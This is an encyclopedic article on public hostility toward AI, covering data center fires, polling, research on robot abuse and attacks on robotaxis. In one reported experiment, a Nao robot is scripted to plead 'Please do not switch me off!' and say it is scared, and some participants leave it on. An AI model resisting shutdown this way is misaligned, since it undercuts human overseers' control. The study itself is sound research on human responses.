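# Public hostility and sabotage aimed at AI systems and their infrastructure

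## What counts as hostility and sabotage

Hostility toward artificial intelligence is a negative attitude to AI systems or their makers, whether or not anyone acts on it. Most people who hold it only voice it. Some march, sue, or vote against new projects. Far fewer break the law. In recent years, people have kicked robots, burned driverless taxis, set fires at data center sites, and attacked the homes of people who build AI or approve data centers. News coverage tends to call all of this "backlash", although a resident who complains at a zoning hearing may have only an opinion in common with someone who throws a firebomb.

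Sabotage is deliberately damaging or disrupting property to achieve a further goal, such as stopping a project or punishing a company. Machine-breaking is an older and more specific practice, in which workers or crowds destroy machines in a dispute over work, wages or livelihood. Robot abuse is conduct toward a robot that would count as aggression if it were directed at a person or an animal. It does not have to damage anything, and the abuser may have no opinion about AI.

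### From opinion to terrorism

The acts that people most often confuse differ in whether they are legal, what they target, whom they are meant to impress, and how much they endanger people.

| Form | Legal? | Target | Intended audience | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile attitude | Yes | None | None | None |
| Lawful protest | Yes | A decision or policy | Officials, companies, the public | Little |
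| Civil disobedience | No, and openly so | A law, decision or project | The public and its conscience | Little, by design |
| Threat | Usually not | A person or organization | Whoever receives it | Fear at once, injury if someone carries it out |
| Vandalism | No | Property | Often nobody | Usually little |
| Sabotage | No | Property whose loss serves a purpose | The owner, sometimes the public | Anywhere from none to severe |
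| Terrorism | No | People, or property in a way that endangers life | A population or a government | High |

These categories are less distinct than the table makes them look. People who sit down in front of a construction truck and wait for the police are practicing civil disobedience, because they act openly and accept the penalty. If they damage the truck at night and leave, the act is vandalism or sabotage, depending on their purpose. Outsiders know less about the purpose than about the act itself, at least until somebody leaves a note or goes on trial.

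Under United States federal law, sabotage counts as "domestic terrorism" only if it is a crime that endangers human life and appears intended to intimidate civilians or to influence the government by intimidation, coercion or mass violence. Setting fire to an occupied building might qualify if the person wanted to coerce a government or frighten the public, but setting fire to an empty shed rarely would. People also disagree about whether the police should apply the broader label "extremist" to opponents of AI.

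Threats are hard to count. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), a briefing from a security research group, reported that online threats to sabotage data centers had multiplied over the previous year. The briefing gives no totals and no rule for distinguishing threats from jokes or angry exaggeration, so it is better evidence that such talk exists than of how common it is or how many of the speakers mean it.

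### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of servers, which are computers that do work for other computers over a network. The servers in an AI data center train models, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers repeatedly using huge amounts of data. They also run the finished models whenever somebody asks a chatbot a question or gives an agent a task. Most people use AI through a phone or a laptop, but the computation usually happens in one of these buildings, which may be hundreds of miles away.

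"AI infrastructure" here means data centers together with their power supply, cooling, network links and construction sites. A data center needs a large, steady supply of electricity. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so it also needs cooling, which often takes water. Network links carry requests in and answers out. Before a data center can operate, it has to be built, and the construction site may be there for a year or more.

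Data centers' need for electricity and water explains much of the local opposition to them. The Soufan Center reports that they consume up to 26% of the electricity in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other place in the world. It also cites an estimate by *The Economist* that data centers use 5% of all electricity in the United States, up from 2% a decade earlier. Neighbors complain of water use and of noise from the cooling equipment, and they doubt the promised benefits, since a finished data center employs few people. Residents could make the same complaints about a data center that had nothing to do with AI.

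Many data centers hold family photographs, bank records or an internet provider's equipment, and data centers look much alike from the road whatever they hold.

### Three questions about any incident

Before adding an incident to a list of attacks on AI, it helps to ask what was hit, who did it and whether AI was the motive, because the answers vary independently.

The target may be an AI system such as a robot, a piece of AI infrastructure, a person connected with AI, or something unrelated to AI. The attacker may be a lone person, an organized group, a crowd, an employee or a foreign state, and very often has not been identified. Hostility to AI is often only part of the motive, and often the motive is unclear. For instance, a burned robotaxi is plainly an AI system, but the people who burned it may have been angry at the police, or at nobody in particular. Two fires show what goes wrong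 when an account leaves out the target, the attacker or the motive.

At about 12:30 a.m. on April 7, 2026, a fire broke out in a distribution center in Ontario, California, some 40 miles east of Los Angeles. The 1.2-million-square-foot building held paper goods for the manufacturer Kimberly-Clark and burned for hours. The twenty employees inside got out safely, and nearby residents had to leave their homes, as NBC Palm Springs reported in *Ontario Warehouse Arsonist Now Faces Federal Charges After Filming Himself Setting Blaze* (2026). Despite the wording of that headline, no court had yet decided whether the suspect set the fire.

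Police arrested Chamel Abdulkarim, a 29-year-old from nearby Highland, the same day. San Bernardino County prosecutors charged him with one count of aggravated arson and six counts of arson of a structure, according to the District Attorney's Office's *Charges Filed in Ontario Kimberly-Clark Distribution Center Fire* (2026). Federal prosecutors also charged him with arson of a building used in interstate and foreign commerce and estimated the damage at about $500 million, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Inland Empire Man Federally Charged with Deliberately Setting Fires*. Abdulkarim, who worked for the logistics company that served the warehouse, has pleaded not guilty, according to FOX LA's *Arson suspect pleads not guilty in $500M Ontario warehouse fire*.

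Prosecutors base the alleged motive on texts and phone calls they attribute to the suspect in the California warehouse fire. He allegedly said, "All you had to do was pay us enough to live," and complained that he had not seen the shareholders working a shift. He also allegedly compared his act to that of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare (Good Morning America, 2026). Federal authorities described the motive as anti-capitalist, according to *Arson suspect in California warehouse fire allegedly compared himself to Luigi Mangione* (2026).

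The building stored paper products, the accused was a worker with a grievance about wages, and the words prosecutors have quoted concern pay and shareholders. Prosecutors selected those words to support a charge, so the quotes cannot rule out other motives, but they give no reason to think AI was one. The fire could be mistaken for an attack on AI because it happened in the same week as attacks on the homes of an AI executive and of a city councilman who had backed a data center, and because warehouse work is a familiar example of work that machines may take over. If the allegations are true, the fire was sabotage, and it most closely resembles machine-breaking, except that a building and its stock burned instead of machines. The target was property, but twenty people were inside, which is why the danger column in the table needs its own entry.

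**The data center in Kathmandu**
In September 2025 Nepal's government moved to ban social media platforms after asking 26 services to register. The Internet Society recounted that protesters, most of them young, took to the streets of the capital on September 8 against the bans and what they saw as corruption and a weak economy, and that the government withdrew its orders the next day. By then security forces had killed at least 19 people, according to *Political crisis in Nepal*, an account of the later attacks on news organizations. *The 2025 Gen Z Uprising in Nepal*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, records at least 75 confirmed civilian deaths by the end of the month.

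During the riots of September 9, demonstrators set fire to CG Park, a business site in the Satungal district. The fire destroyed the data center of CG Net, an internet provider owned by the Chaudhary Group, along with most of the servers and network equipment its service relied on (Nepaliict, *CG Net Data Center Destroyed by Arson Attack*, 2025). The company was still restoring connections about a week later. A second provider, Vianet, lost service the same afternoon. According to Nepaliict, Vianet's data center was on the fourth floor of a building that also housed Kantipur Media Group, whose premises the rioters burned. Vianet's servers may well have burned because they shared a building with the media group.

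The Soufan Center wrote that the Satungal fire disrupted internet access nationwide, but reports from closer by describe less disruption. ICT Frame's *CG's Internet Service Halted After Arson Attack on Data Center* (2025) reported that thousands of customers lost their connection, and early traffic measurements published by the Internet Society showed slight to moderate disruption. NepaliTelecom's *Gen Z protests remind how critical digital assets are to Nepal* (2025) reported that the country's communications as a whole kept working and the government's main data center escaped damage, though many agencies lost servers.

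The fire in Satungal is hardly any evidence of hostility to AI, though it looks like a stronger case than the one in California because a data center did burn. The building served an internet provider, and The Soufan Center notes that it was not an AI data center. A crowd burned it during a national uprising over corruption, censorship and the killing of protesters, so the fire is evidence of how crowds treat the property of the powerful during a revolt. The Soufan Center mentions it because such buildings could become symbolic targets if people come to blame AI for unemployment and inequality. That forecast may turn out to be right.

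### How common the attitude is

A negative view of AI is now the norm in the United States. In late September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). Another 27% of adults chose "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). A person can like AI and still want it to develop more slowly, so it would be odd to call everyone in the 64% hostile.

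Single polls are sensitive to wording, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It includes only surveys with random samples, which excludes the many online polls that anyone can sign up for. All five leaned negative. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the answer in between. In 2021, concerned adults outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one, though Pew described AI slightly differently that year.

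The effect of question wording on poll results is clearest for human extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% in the headlines. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could truthfully give either answer. A few weeks later, a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* asked people to rate the risk itself, and 33% called the risk of extinction high, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

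In the same ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. About two-thirds opposed building new data centers in the country, and even more opposed building them nearby. An earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition. In February and March 2026, 49% opposed "the construction of new data centers in your area" and 21% favored it (*AI Topline*, 2026). The difference may be partly because 30% chose "neither", and opinion may also have hardened between the two polls.

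Americans are unusual in this. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness about AI are almost equally common across 32 countries, and the same people often report both. Respondents in Asia and Latin America lean toward excitement, while those in Europe and North America lean toward nervousness. Gallup found more adults with positive than with negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

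These figures measure attitudes, not readiness to act, let alone to break something. In the ABC poll, 17% of adults called AI "extremely bad" for society, which corresponds to more than 40 million people, but almost none of them have attacked anything. Even ordinary political action lags far behind stated fear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

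Poll questions about whether violence is acceptable come somewhat closer to measuring conduct. The Soufan Center cites an Emerson College poll, taken after the UnitedHealthcare killing, in which 41% of respondents aged 18 to 29 called it acceptable or somewhat acceptable. The question concerned a health insurer and an act someone else had already committed. The result roughly indicates how many young Americans might excuse an attack on an executive, but not how many would carry one out.

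## Why people mistreat robots

Research on robot abuse examines what people do to machines within reach, rather than what they say about AI in polls. Most of this research concerns social robots, which are built to move and talk among people. Dražen Brščić and colleagues, who watched children with a robot in a Japanese shopping mall, defined abuse as any physical violence or persistent offensiveness, in words or actions, that conflicts with the robot's role or with its likeness to a person or an animal. By this definition, a child who keeps stepping in front of a robot for ten minutes is abusing it, but someone who does so once to see if it stops is not.

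### Children in a shopping mall

Brščić's team sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie II, on patrol through a shopping complex in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone in its path to step aside and, if the person did not move, went in the opposite direction. Children often did not move, especially when they were in groups with no adult watching. Elektor Magazine's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* reports that they encircled the robot, called it names and covered its sensors, and that some went on to kick and beat it and bend its joints.

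The team then wrote a program to move the robot away before abuse began. It uses a statistical model to predict when children will misbehave, without trying to explain why. Sensors track the people nearby and estimate their heights, and the program treats anyone shorter than 1.4 meters as a child. The model then calculates the probability of abuse from how long the interaction has lasted, how many people are walking past, and whether an adult is present. The program also simulates how pedestrians would move if the robot went in different directions, and compares the risk of abuse in each case. When abuse looks likely, the robot heads for a busier area or toward an adult, who may well be a parent.

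Abuse in the mall became less frequent when the robot used this program. But Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that a robot is not doing its job while it is running away.

Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues obtained usable interviews about motives from 23 children aged five to nine whose abuse of a robot was serious and included physical contact. According to Elektor Magazine, 35% gave enjoyment as their reason, 22% curiosity, and 17% following other children. The magazine puts the total at 28 children, but the percentages only work out for 23, as eight, five and four children. Most of the 23 thought of the robot as human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it.

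Evidently, not all of these children hit the robot because they thought it was an object. The researchers interviewed only children who had been abusive, so the interviews cannot show how they differed from other children. A six-year-old may also tell an adult "I was curious" rather than admit to a less acceptable reason.

Later work in the same line of research, summarized by Nishiwaki and colleagues, found that abuse escalates in steps. A child typically starts after seeing another child do it, and once several have joined in, the abuse is very difficult to stop.

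### People under orders to harm a robot

Ethics boards are unlikely to approve an experiment that lets people abuse each other, but robots are easier to use. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) adapted the American psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Milgram had told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. Bartneck and Hu replaced the actor with a robot.

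Bartneck and Hu asked 20 students and employees of a technical university in Eindhoven to teach a robot 20 word combinations and raise the shock by 15 volts after each mistake. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and a synthesized voice said things like "Please, please stop." If participants wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them on up to three times. All 20 went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, where a human learner was close by. When another team used a virtual character visible on a display, 17 of 23 participants went to the maximum.

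People probably have fewer scruples about hurting robots than about hurting people, but the size of the difference is much less certain. Bartneck and Hu compared their Dutch participants with Americans whom Milgram had tested decades earlier. Everyone in their study reached the top of the shock scale, so nobody can tell how much further they would have gone. Many may also have assumed that a robot cannot feel a shock, although the participants did show compassion for it.

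In a harsher test by Bartneck and Hu, 25 design students each spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. The "smart" robots had both light sensors turned up and followed the beam easily, while the "stupid" ones had one sensor turned down and kept veering off. A computer then announced, in every case, that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter told the student to kill it with a hammer before it could pass on its genes. All the students complied. They hit the "stupid" robots about three times as many times as the "smart" ones, but the number of pieces and the level of damage did not differ reliably between the two groups.

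The number of blows is an awkward measure, because one hard, accurate blow may do more damage than ten taps. A student who felt sorry for the robot might also have tried to destroy it quickly. Bartneck and Hu thought the smarter robots might have seemed more alive, but admitted that the robots might just have seemed more expensive. The video camera failed to record sound for two-thirds of the sessions, so the researchers could not measure how long people hesitated. They called their results more an indication than a proof.

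Nearly all the students in the usable recordings giggled or laughed as they hit the robot. Some also said they felt bad about it, and Milgram's participants had laughed too, apparently from strain. Laughter in a video of someone kicking a robot is therefore weak evidence that the person is enjoying it.

A deeper problem with both experiments as studies of abuse is that the participants were following instructions from the robot's owner, who stood there asking them to break it. The results show how little people resist when someone in charge wants a robot harmed, but they don't explain why a child in a mall would kick one unprompted.

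### Whether the robot seems to have a mind

People who bully others often see their victims as less than fully human. Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, looked for the same process in verbal abuse of a virtual robot. They measured how much mind, meaning thoughts and feelings, each participant attributed to the robot. They also primed some participants to feel powerful and varied how human the robot looked. The less mind participants attributed to the robot, the more aggressive their responses were. A human-like appearance did not predict aggression by itself.

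This finding does not establish which came first. Someone who has just insulted a robot has a motive for deciding that it cannot feel insulted. *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) found that visible harm led people to attribute more mind to a figure. Its 253 participants viewed pictured scenes in which someone meant well or ill toward a robotic or human figure. Raising a robot's apparent mind does not reliably protect it, either. Experimenters have changed how acceptable people find robot abuse by telling them about the robot's mind, without making them less likely to mistreat it.

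The Osaka findings may be compatible with Keijsers and Bartneck's, even though many of the children thought the robot could notice what they did. A child who wants a reaction needs a target that seems able to react, so a robot that seemed to have no mind would be dull to tease, while one that seemed to have a highly developed mind might inspire pity or fear. Nobody has tested the same people with robots across that whole range.

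Research from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on onlookers. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 adults a 35-second video of people mistreating one of three robots: a many-legged "spider", a plain two-legged machine or a humanoid. Average self-reported anger was 3.0 for the spider, 4.2 for the two-legged robot and 4.1 for the humanoid. Software that analyzed viewers' faces through webcams detected the most anger over the two-legged robot, which viewers also found the most unsettling. The "uncanny valley" is the idea that almost-human machines repel people, but Yang and colleagues concluded that this unease strengthens the urge to protect rather than dampening moral concern.

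That conclusion rests on three video clips. In one, a person tears off the spider's legs one at a time, while in the others people kick and shove the robots, so the difference in anger may come from how the robots are treated rather than from their shape. Viewers also rated the two-legged robot and the humanoid about equally human. It is safer to conclude that people get angrier when the victim has a roughly human form, which fits older studies of empathy for robots.

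Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, sorted viewers by moral outlook. The sample size, average age and anger scores match those of the 2025 paper, so this looks like a second analysis of the same people and not independent confirmation. Viewers of every outlook who saw the spider robot tended to reason in terms of ownership. One wrote, "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'." Viewers of the more human-like robots more often condemned the character of the people kicking them, and among those who put most weight on tradition and group loyalty, about 40% supported some legal protection for robots.

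The recent studies measure how people feel while watching robot abuse, rather than how they act. A robot's human shape affects onlookers, but Keijsers and Bartneck found no direct effect on the abusers.

### Abusers online

In *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018) tested whether people who abuse robots otherwise behave like anybody else, as they would if robots brought out cruelty in everyone. They studied messages sent to the Twitter accounts of two robots with female faces, Bina48 and Sophia. They picked 20 users who had sent one of the robots an abusive message and 20 who had sent a harmless one, then read 50 other tweets from each user, 2,000 in all. They counted sexual, racist and violent remarks as abusive, along with plain insults such as calling the robot stupid.

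Users who abused the robots were abusive in 15% of their other tweets, against 3% for the comparison group. This is a large difference for a sample of 40, and it suggests that robot abuse comes disproportionately from people who are unpleasant in general. But the 50 tweets came from just before and after the message to the robot, so Strait and colleagues could not tell whether the abusive users were generally unpleasant or just in a bad mood that week.

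Reported rates of such abuse depend heavily on the setting and on what researchers count. Strait and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 8% for physical abuse, in the Osaka work, to just under half for verbal aggression. In one school trial of a virtual character, nearly 40% of students abused it, often with sexual remarks, despite adult supervision.

### The destruction of hitchBOT

The most famous target of robot abuse is hitchBOT, a robot that could not move by itself. Two researchers in Canada, Frauke Zeller and David Smith, created it to see whether strangers would help it travel. It had a bucket for a body, foam arms and rubber boots, and it could hold a simple conversation. Drivers took it across Canada from Halifax to Victoria in 2014, and others later carried it around Germany. It set out across the United States in July 2015, but two weeks later someone in Philadelphia tore off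 its head and arms.

Nobody publicly identified the attacker, so the motive is unknown, and nothing connects the attack with a view about robots or AI. The attack therefore reveals very little about Philadelphia or Americans, although commentators asked what it revealed about them.

The destruction of hitchBOT is also weak evidence that people in general are hostile to robots. If only one person in a thousand would wreck an unattended robot, and hitchBOT met a hundred people a day, it would last about ten days on average. A robot that travels without a minder can be destroyed even in a society where almost everyone is kind to it, and many strangers did go out of their way to help hitchBOT.

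### Robots that plead, hide or get angry

Designers have tried to discourage people from mistreating robots through what the robots say. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested a plea in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions about topics such as pizza and pasta. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half the participants, the robot responded, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

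Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead to stay on, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off despite the plea took an average of 10 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds when the robot made no plea. Some who left it on felt sorry for it or did not want to go against its will, while others were surprised or curious about what it would do next. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike beforehand did not significantly affect the decision.

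In a laboratory study by Horstmann and colleagues, a robot's plea not to be switched off worked on only a minority of the people who heard it. Thirty switched it off anyway. Among people with strongly negative attitudes toward robots, the plea made no detectable difference to how long they waited. Switching off a machine is ordinary behavior, not abuse, but a robot's show of distress may likewise have least effect on the people most inclined to harm it.

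Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands offered participants a choice between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. Most were happy to shake a silent robot. When the robot made pitiful sounds, they tended to choose the boring task. Wieringa has warned that companies could exploit this sympathy, for example with a virtual pet that whimpers until its owner pays for food.

Pleas have done worse with children in public places. Appeals to pity do not seem to work well, and neither do polite or emotional words, according to earlier research that Nishiwaki and colleagues review. One team had the impression that most of the emotions its robot showed made boys rougher, and that only anger held them back.

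Nishiwaki and colleagues tested anger directly. They recruited 24 children aged seven to nine and planned four six-minute breaks for each child in a room with a patrolling robot, which wore a different hat and name tag each time. The robot broke down during one child's session, so the results cover 23 children. In one break the robot only repeated polite requests to move. In the others it acted out furious, quiet or scolding anger. A software counter that started at zero controlled how angry the robot appeared. It rose by two points for every second that a child blocked the way and fell by half a point for every second the way was clear. Mild anger began at 65 points, after about 33 seconds of blocking, and strong anger at 95, after about 48 seconds.

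The robot's fury reduced the average number of obstructions from 4.65 to 2.91. Quiet anger and scolding had no significant effect, and no kind of anger significantly shortened the total time that children spent in the robot's way. The scolding robot used long words and seemed smarter to the children than the other angry robots, yet they still obstructed it, contrary to what Bartneck and Hu's hammer experiment would suggest. In interviews afterward, 13 of the 23 children mentioned curiosity or amusement. One child found the robot scary but wanted to hear what it would say.

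An adult working with the researchers showed these children how to block the robot and invited them to try, so their abuse was not spontaneous, at least at first. Their remarks still suggest that any reaction may reward a child who wants to see what happens next, and a robot with a large stock of angry phrases has many reactions to discover. Displays of distress and anger probably discourage people who already feel uneasy and entertain those who want to see a reaction. The experiments so far have been too short to establish whether people eventually lose interest.

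Other designs try to discourage abuse without appealing to the abuser. A turtle-shaped robot called Shelly pulls its head and limbs into its shell for a while when children hit it, which ends the fun. This reduced abuse in an early test when the pause was the right length, but like running away, it stops the robot from doing anything else. Researchers have also tried to get bystanders to intervene by having the robot react emotionally or having other robots nearby react. People intervened more often, but Nishiwaki and colleagues note that both tests took place in laboratories with small robots and only two people present.

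One could also argue for teaching the child instead of changing the robot. Nishiwaki and colleagues take seriously the objection that a machine should never frighten people, and ask who would be responsible if a child were badly scared. The usual reply is that children who are allowed to bully a robot may learn to bully each other. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Twitter study found that the same people abuse both robots and humans, but it did not show that one habit causes the other.

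### Comparing the explanations

The explanations for robot abuse are compatible, and several may apply to the same kick. They do make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | People stop once the robot has nothing new to show | Children often give this reason, but no study has lasted long enough to test the prediction |
| Entertainment | Livelier reactions attract more abuse | The most common reason in Osaka, though fury reduced obstructions |
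| Low attribution of mind | The less a robot seems to think or feel, the worse people treat it | True of verbal abuse in adults, doubtful for children |
| Group behavior | Abuse spreads by copying and drops when adults are near | Well supported in the mall, no help with lone users online |
| General antisociality | Robot abusers also abuse people | Supported by one small study of Twitter users |
| Threat to jobs or identity | People with the most to lose from robots abuse them most | Little direct evidence |

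Feeling threatened is the explanation that would connect robot abuse most closely with hostility toward AI, but it has the weakest support. Fear of losing a job can't explain why five-year-olds mistreat robots. Strait and colleagues recount that when hospitals introduced a delivery robot, some staff treated it badly and locked it away when they could, while others used it to make their day easier. Fear for their jobs might explain the first group's behaviour, but so might annoyance at a robot that kept getting in the way. Keijsers and others have tried making people feel threatened by robots before a task with one, but Nishiwaki and colleagues list power, physical embodiment and mind attribution, not threat, as the factors that line of work found to matter.

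Robots can also threaten people's identity in ways unrelated to work. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* quotes the neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska, who suggested in 2019 that people may ostracize robots as an out-group, much as they do human outsiders. If so, abuse should be worst among people who feel strongly that humans and machines are on opposite sides. Researchers could test this fairly easily by measuring those feelings first and then watching how people treat a robot, but most of the studies here measured either attitudes or conduct, not both.

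### From robot abuse to sabotage

None of these researchers followed people who mistreat robots to see whether they later damaged property for a cause, but there are good reasons to doubt that many would. The abuse in the mall was impulsive and face to face, and it ended when the robot left. Sabotage serves a goal beyond the damage and often takes planning. The children in Osaka wanted a reaction, which a data center does not provide. Strait's Twitter users were abusive in general, while a saboteur might be hostile to only one company.

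The hammer experiment, in which 25 ordinary students destroyed a robot because a stranger gave them a reason, is less relevant to sabotage than it may look. The stranger represented the robot's owner, so the students broke no law and risked no punishment, whereas someone who sets fire to a construction site has no permission and can be punished.

In the research, onlookers felt for robots with a roughly human shape, but in the spider's case they mostly cited property law. A data center is even less like a person than the spider was, so sympathy for the machines is unlikely to keep people from damaging one. That leaves respect for the law, fear of getting caught and concern for anyone inside as restraints.

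The findings from the mall probably apply best to crowds. Children copied one another, the abuse escalated in steps, and it was worst where no adult was watching. People gathered around a stopped driverless taxi at night may behave similarly, whatever they think of AI.

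## Attacks on robotaxis and delivery robots

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, and delivery robots, which carry food along sidewalks, are the AI systems that strangers can most easily reach. Unlike the robots in most experiments, they belong to companies that can call the police or sue, and a robotaxi may have people inside. Most of the well-known attacks on American robotaxis have hit cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. This may be due more to Waymo's size than to its reputation, because in June 2025 it was the only company selling robotaxi rides in several American markets, according to Fortune (2025).

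### Test cars and traffic cones

Waymo began testing self-driving vans in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, and over the next two years people attacked them at least two dozen times. They threw rocks, slashed a tire and tried to force vans off the road. An employee usually sat behind the wheel, so the attacks put someone in danger even when the van had no passengers. Few attackers explained their motives as clearly as one man, whom police arrested after he allegedly pointed a gun at a van. He told police he hated the cars and mentioned that an Uber had killed someone, apparently meaning the pedestrian whom an Uber test car hit in neighboring Tempe in March 2018.

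In San Francisco in the summer of 2023, activists stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise were asking state regulators for permission to sell rides around the clock. Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the protest, wanted fewer cars of any kind and complained that robotaxis got in the way of buses and fire engines and filmed the streets. The group opposed the robotaxis themselves, but not mainly because they used AI. The cones did no lasting damage. The protest was closer to civil disobedience than to vandalism, as Waymo called it, because its purpose was to influence a public decision. The regulators still approved the expansion.

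### A fire in Chinatown and a series of slashed tires

On February 10, 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside, as Fortune (2024) reported. One video shows people cheering as someone starts hitting the windows with a skateboard. A witness said the attack began when a small traffic holdup formed behind the Waymo and someone jumped onto its hood, according to Autobody News' *Waymo Driverless Robotaxi Attacked, Set on Fire in San Francisco*. The car burned, and police later charged a juvenile with starting the fire by throwing a lit firework into it, according to NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests*.

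Nobody has established what the people in that crowd thought of driverless cars. An annoying delay, fireworks already in hand and a cheering audience could explain the fire, even if no one involved had any view about AI. The crowd's behavior escalated in a similar way to that of the children in the Osaka mall.

Four months later, someone slashed the tires of Waymos across San Francisco over three days. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office (2024) charged one resident with 17 counts of vandalism and said the cars' cameras had recorded every incident. The defendant pleaded not guilty. KQED reported that police also accused the defendant of slashing the tires of a rental car, the tow truck that came to collect it, and five ordinary vehicles with people in them. If those allegations are true, the slashings are hard to describe as a campaign against robotaxis, even though most of the damaged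 cars were Waymos.

### Los Angeles, June 2025

The most widely seen attack took place on June 8, 2025, during protests in downtown Los Angeles against immigration raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Protesters smashed the windows of a row of parked Waymos, slashed their tires, painted them with anti-ICE slogans and set them on fire, according to *Why Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025). At least five burned to the ground, according to *Waymo cars set on fire as Los Angeles immigration raids protests continue* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2025). The police warned that burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases, so the fires endangered bystanders and firefighters even though the cars were empty.

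People offered at least four explanations. The simplest is that the cars happened to be there. According to Carscoops, Waymo told CBS News that it did not believe anyone had deliberately targeted its vehicles, which were merely "present during the protests". Waymo has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it has some support, since the slogans concerned immigration and Fortune reported that rental scooters were damaged too. *The Wall Street Journal* offered a related explanation, that protesters wanted to block traffic, for which almost any vehicle would do.

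Another explanation is the cars' cameras. A Waymo films its surroundings in order to drive, and in April 2025 the technology news site 404 Media had reported that Los Angeles police obtained a Waymo's footage for a hit-and-run investigation. The researcher Chris Gilliard had told Bloomberg in 2023 that such cars were "essentially surveillance cameras on wheels". Protesters who feared identification would have had a practical reason to dislike the cars, whatever they thought of self-driving software, but this does not show that the people who lit the fires had that motive.

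The fourth explanation treats the car as a symbol of a rich company that nobody need feel sorry for. The labor and climate organizer Elise Joshi wrote, "There is no human element to Waymo," and accused politicians of using the company as an excuse to cut public transit. De Guzman and Sutherland quote this and similar posts, which show how some activists judged the burnings afterward but are weaker evidence of why they happened. 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) states that its reporters did not know why anyone had burned a particular car, or even how the cars had got there.

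By June 17, 2025, Los Angeles prosecutors had charged 30 people over the immigration protests, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *District Attorney Hochman Announces Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests* (2025). The office described five of the cases, none of which concerned a Waymo. The only arson charge among them was over a Highway Patrol vehicle. It is unclear from the announcement whether any of the other 25 defendants faced charges over the taxis.

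### Robotaxis since then

Later cases have mostly involved one or two people rather than crowds. In August 2025, prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man with four counts of vandalism against Waymos in San Francisco's South of Market district, including one under a provision for people with earlier vandalism convictions, according to *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (San Francisco District Attorney's Office, 2025). In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood on a Saturday afternoon. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that he faced possible vandalism charges.

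In May 2026, two people smashed the windshield of a driverless car in San Francisco's Marina district while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. He couldn't honk the horn or get customer service to move the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson feared for his life. Police recorded it as "malicious mischief". Driverless cars generally stay put if moving might hit a person, a rule that protects pedestrians but left Watson stuck. A human driver might have got away, though NBC News points out that nobody can know that about any particular case.

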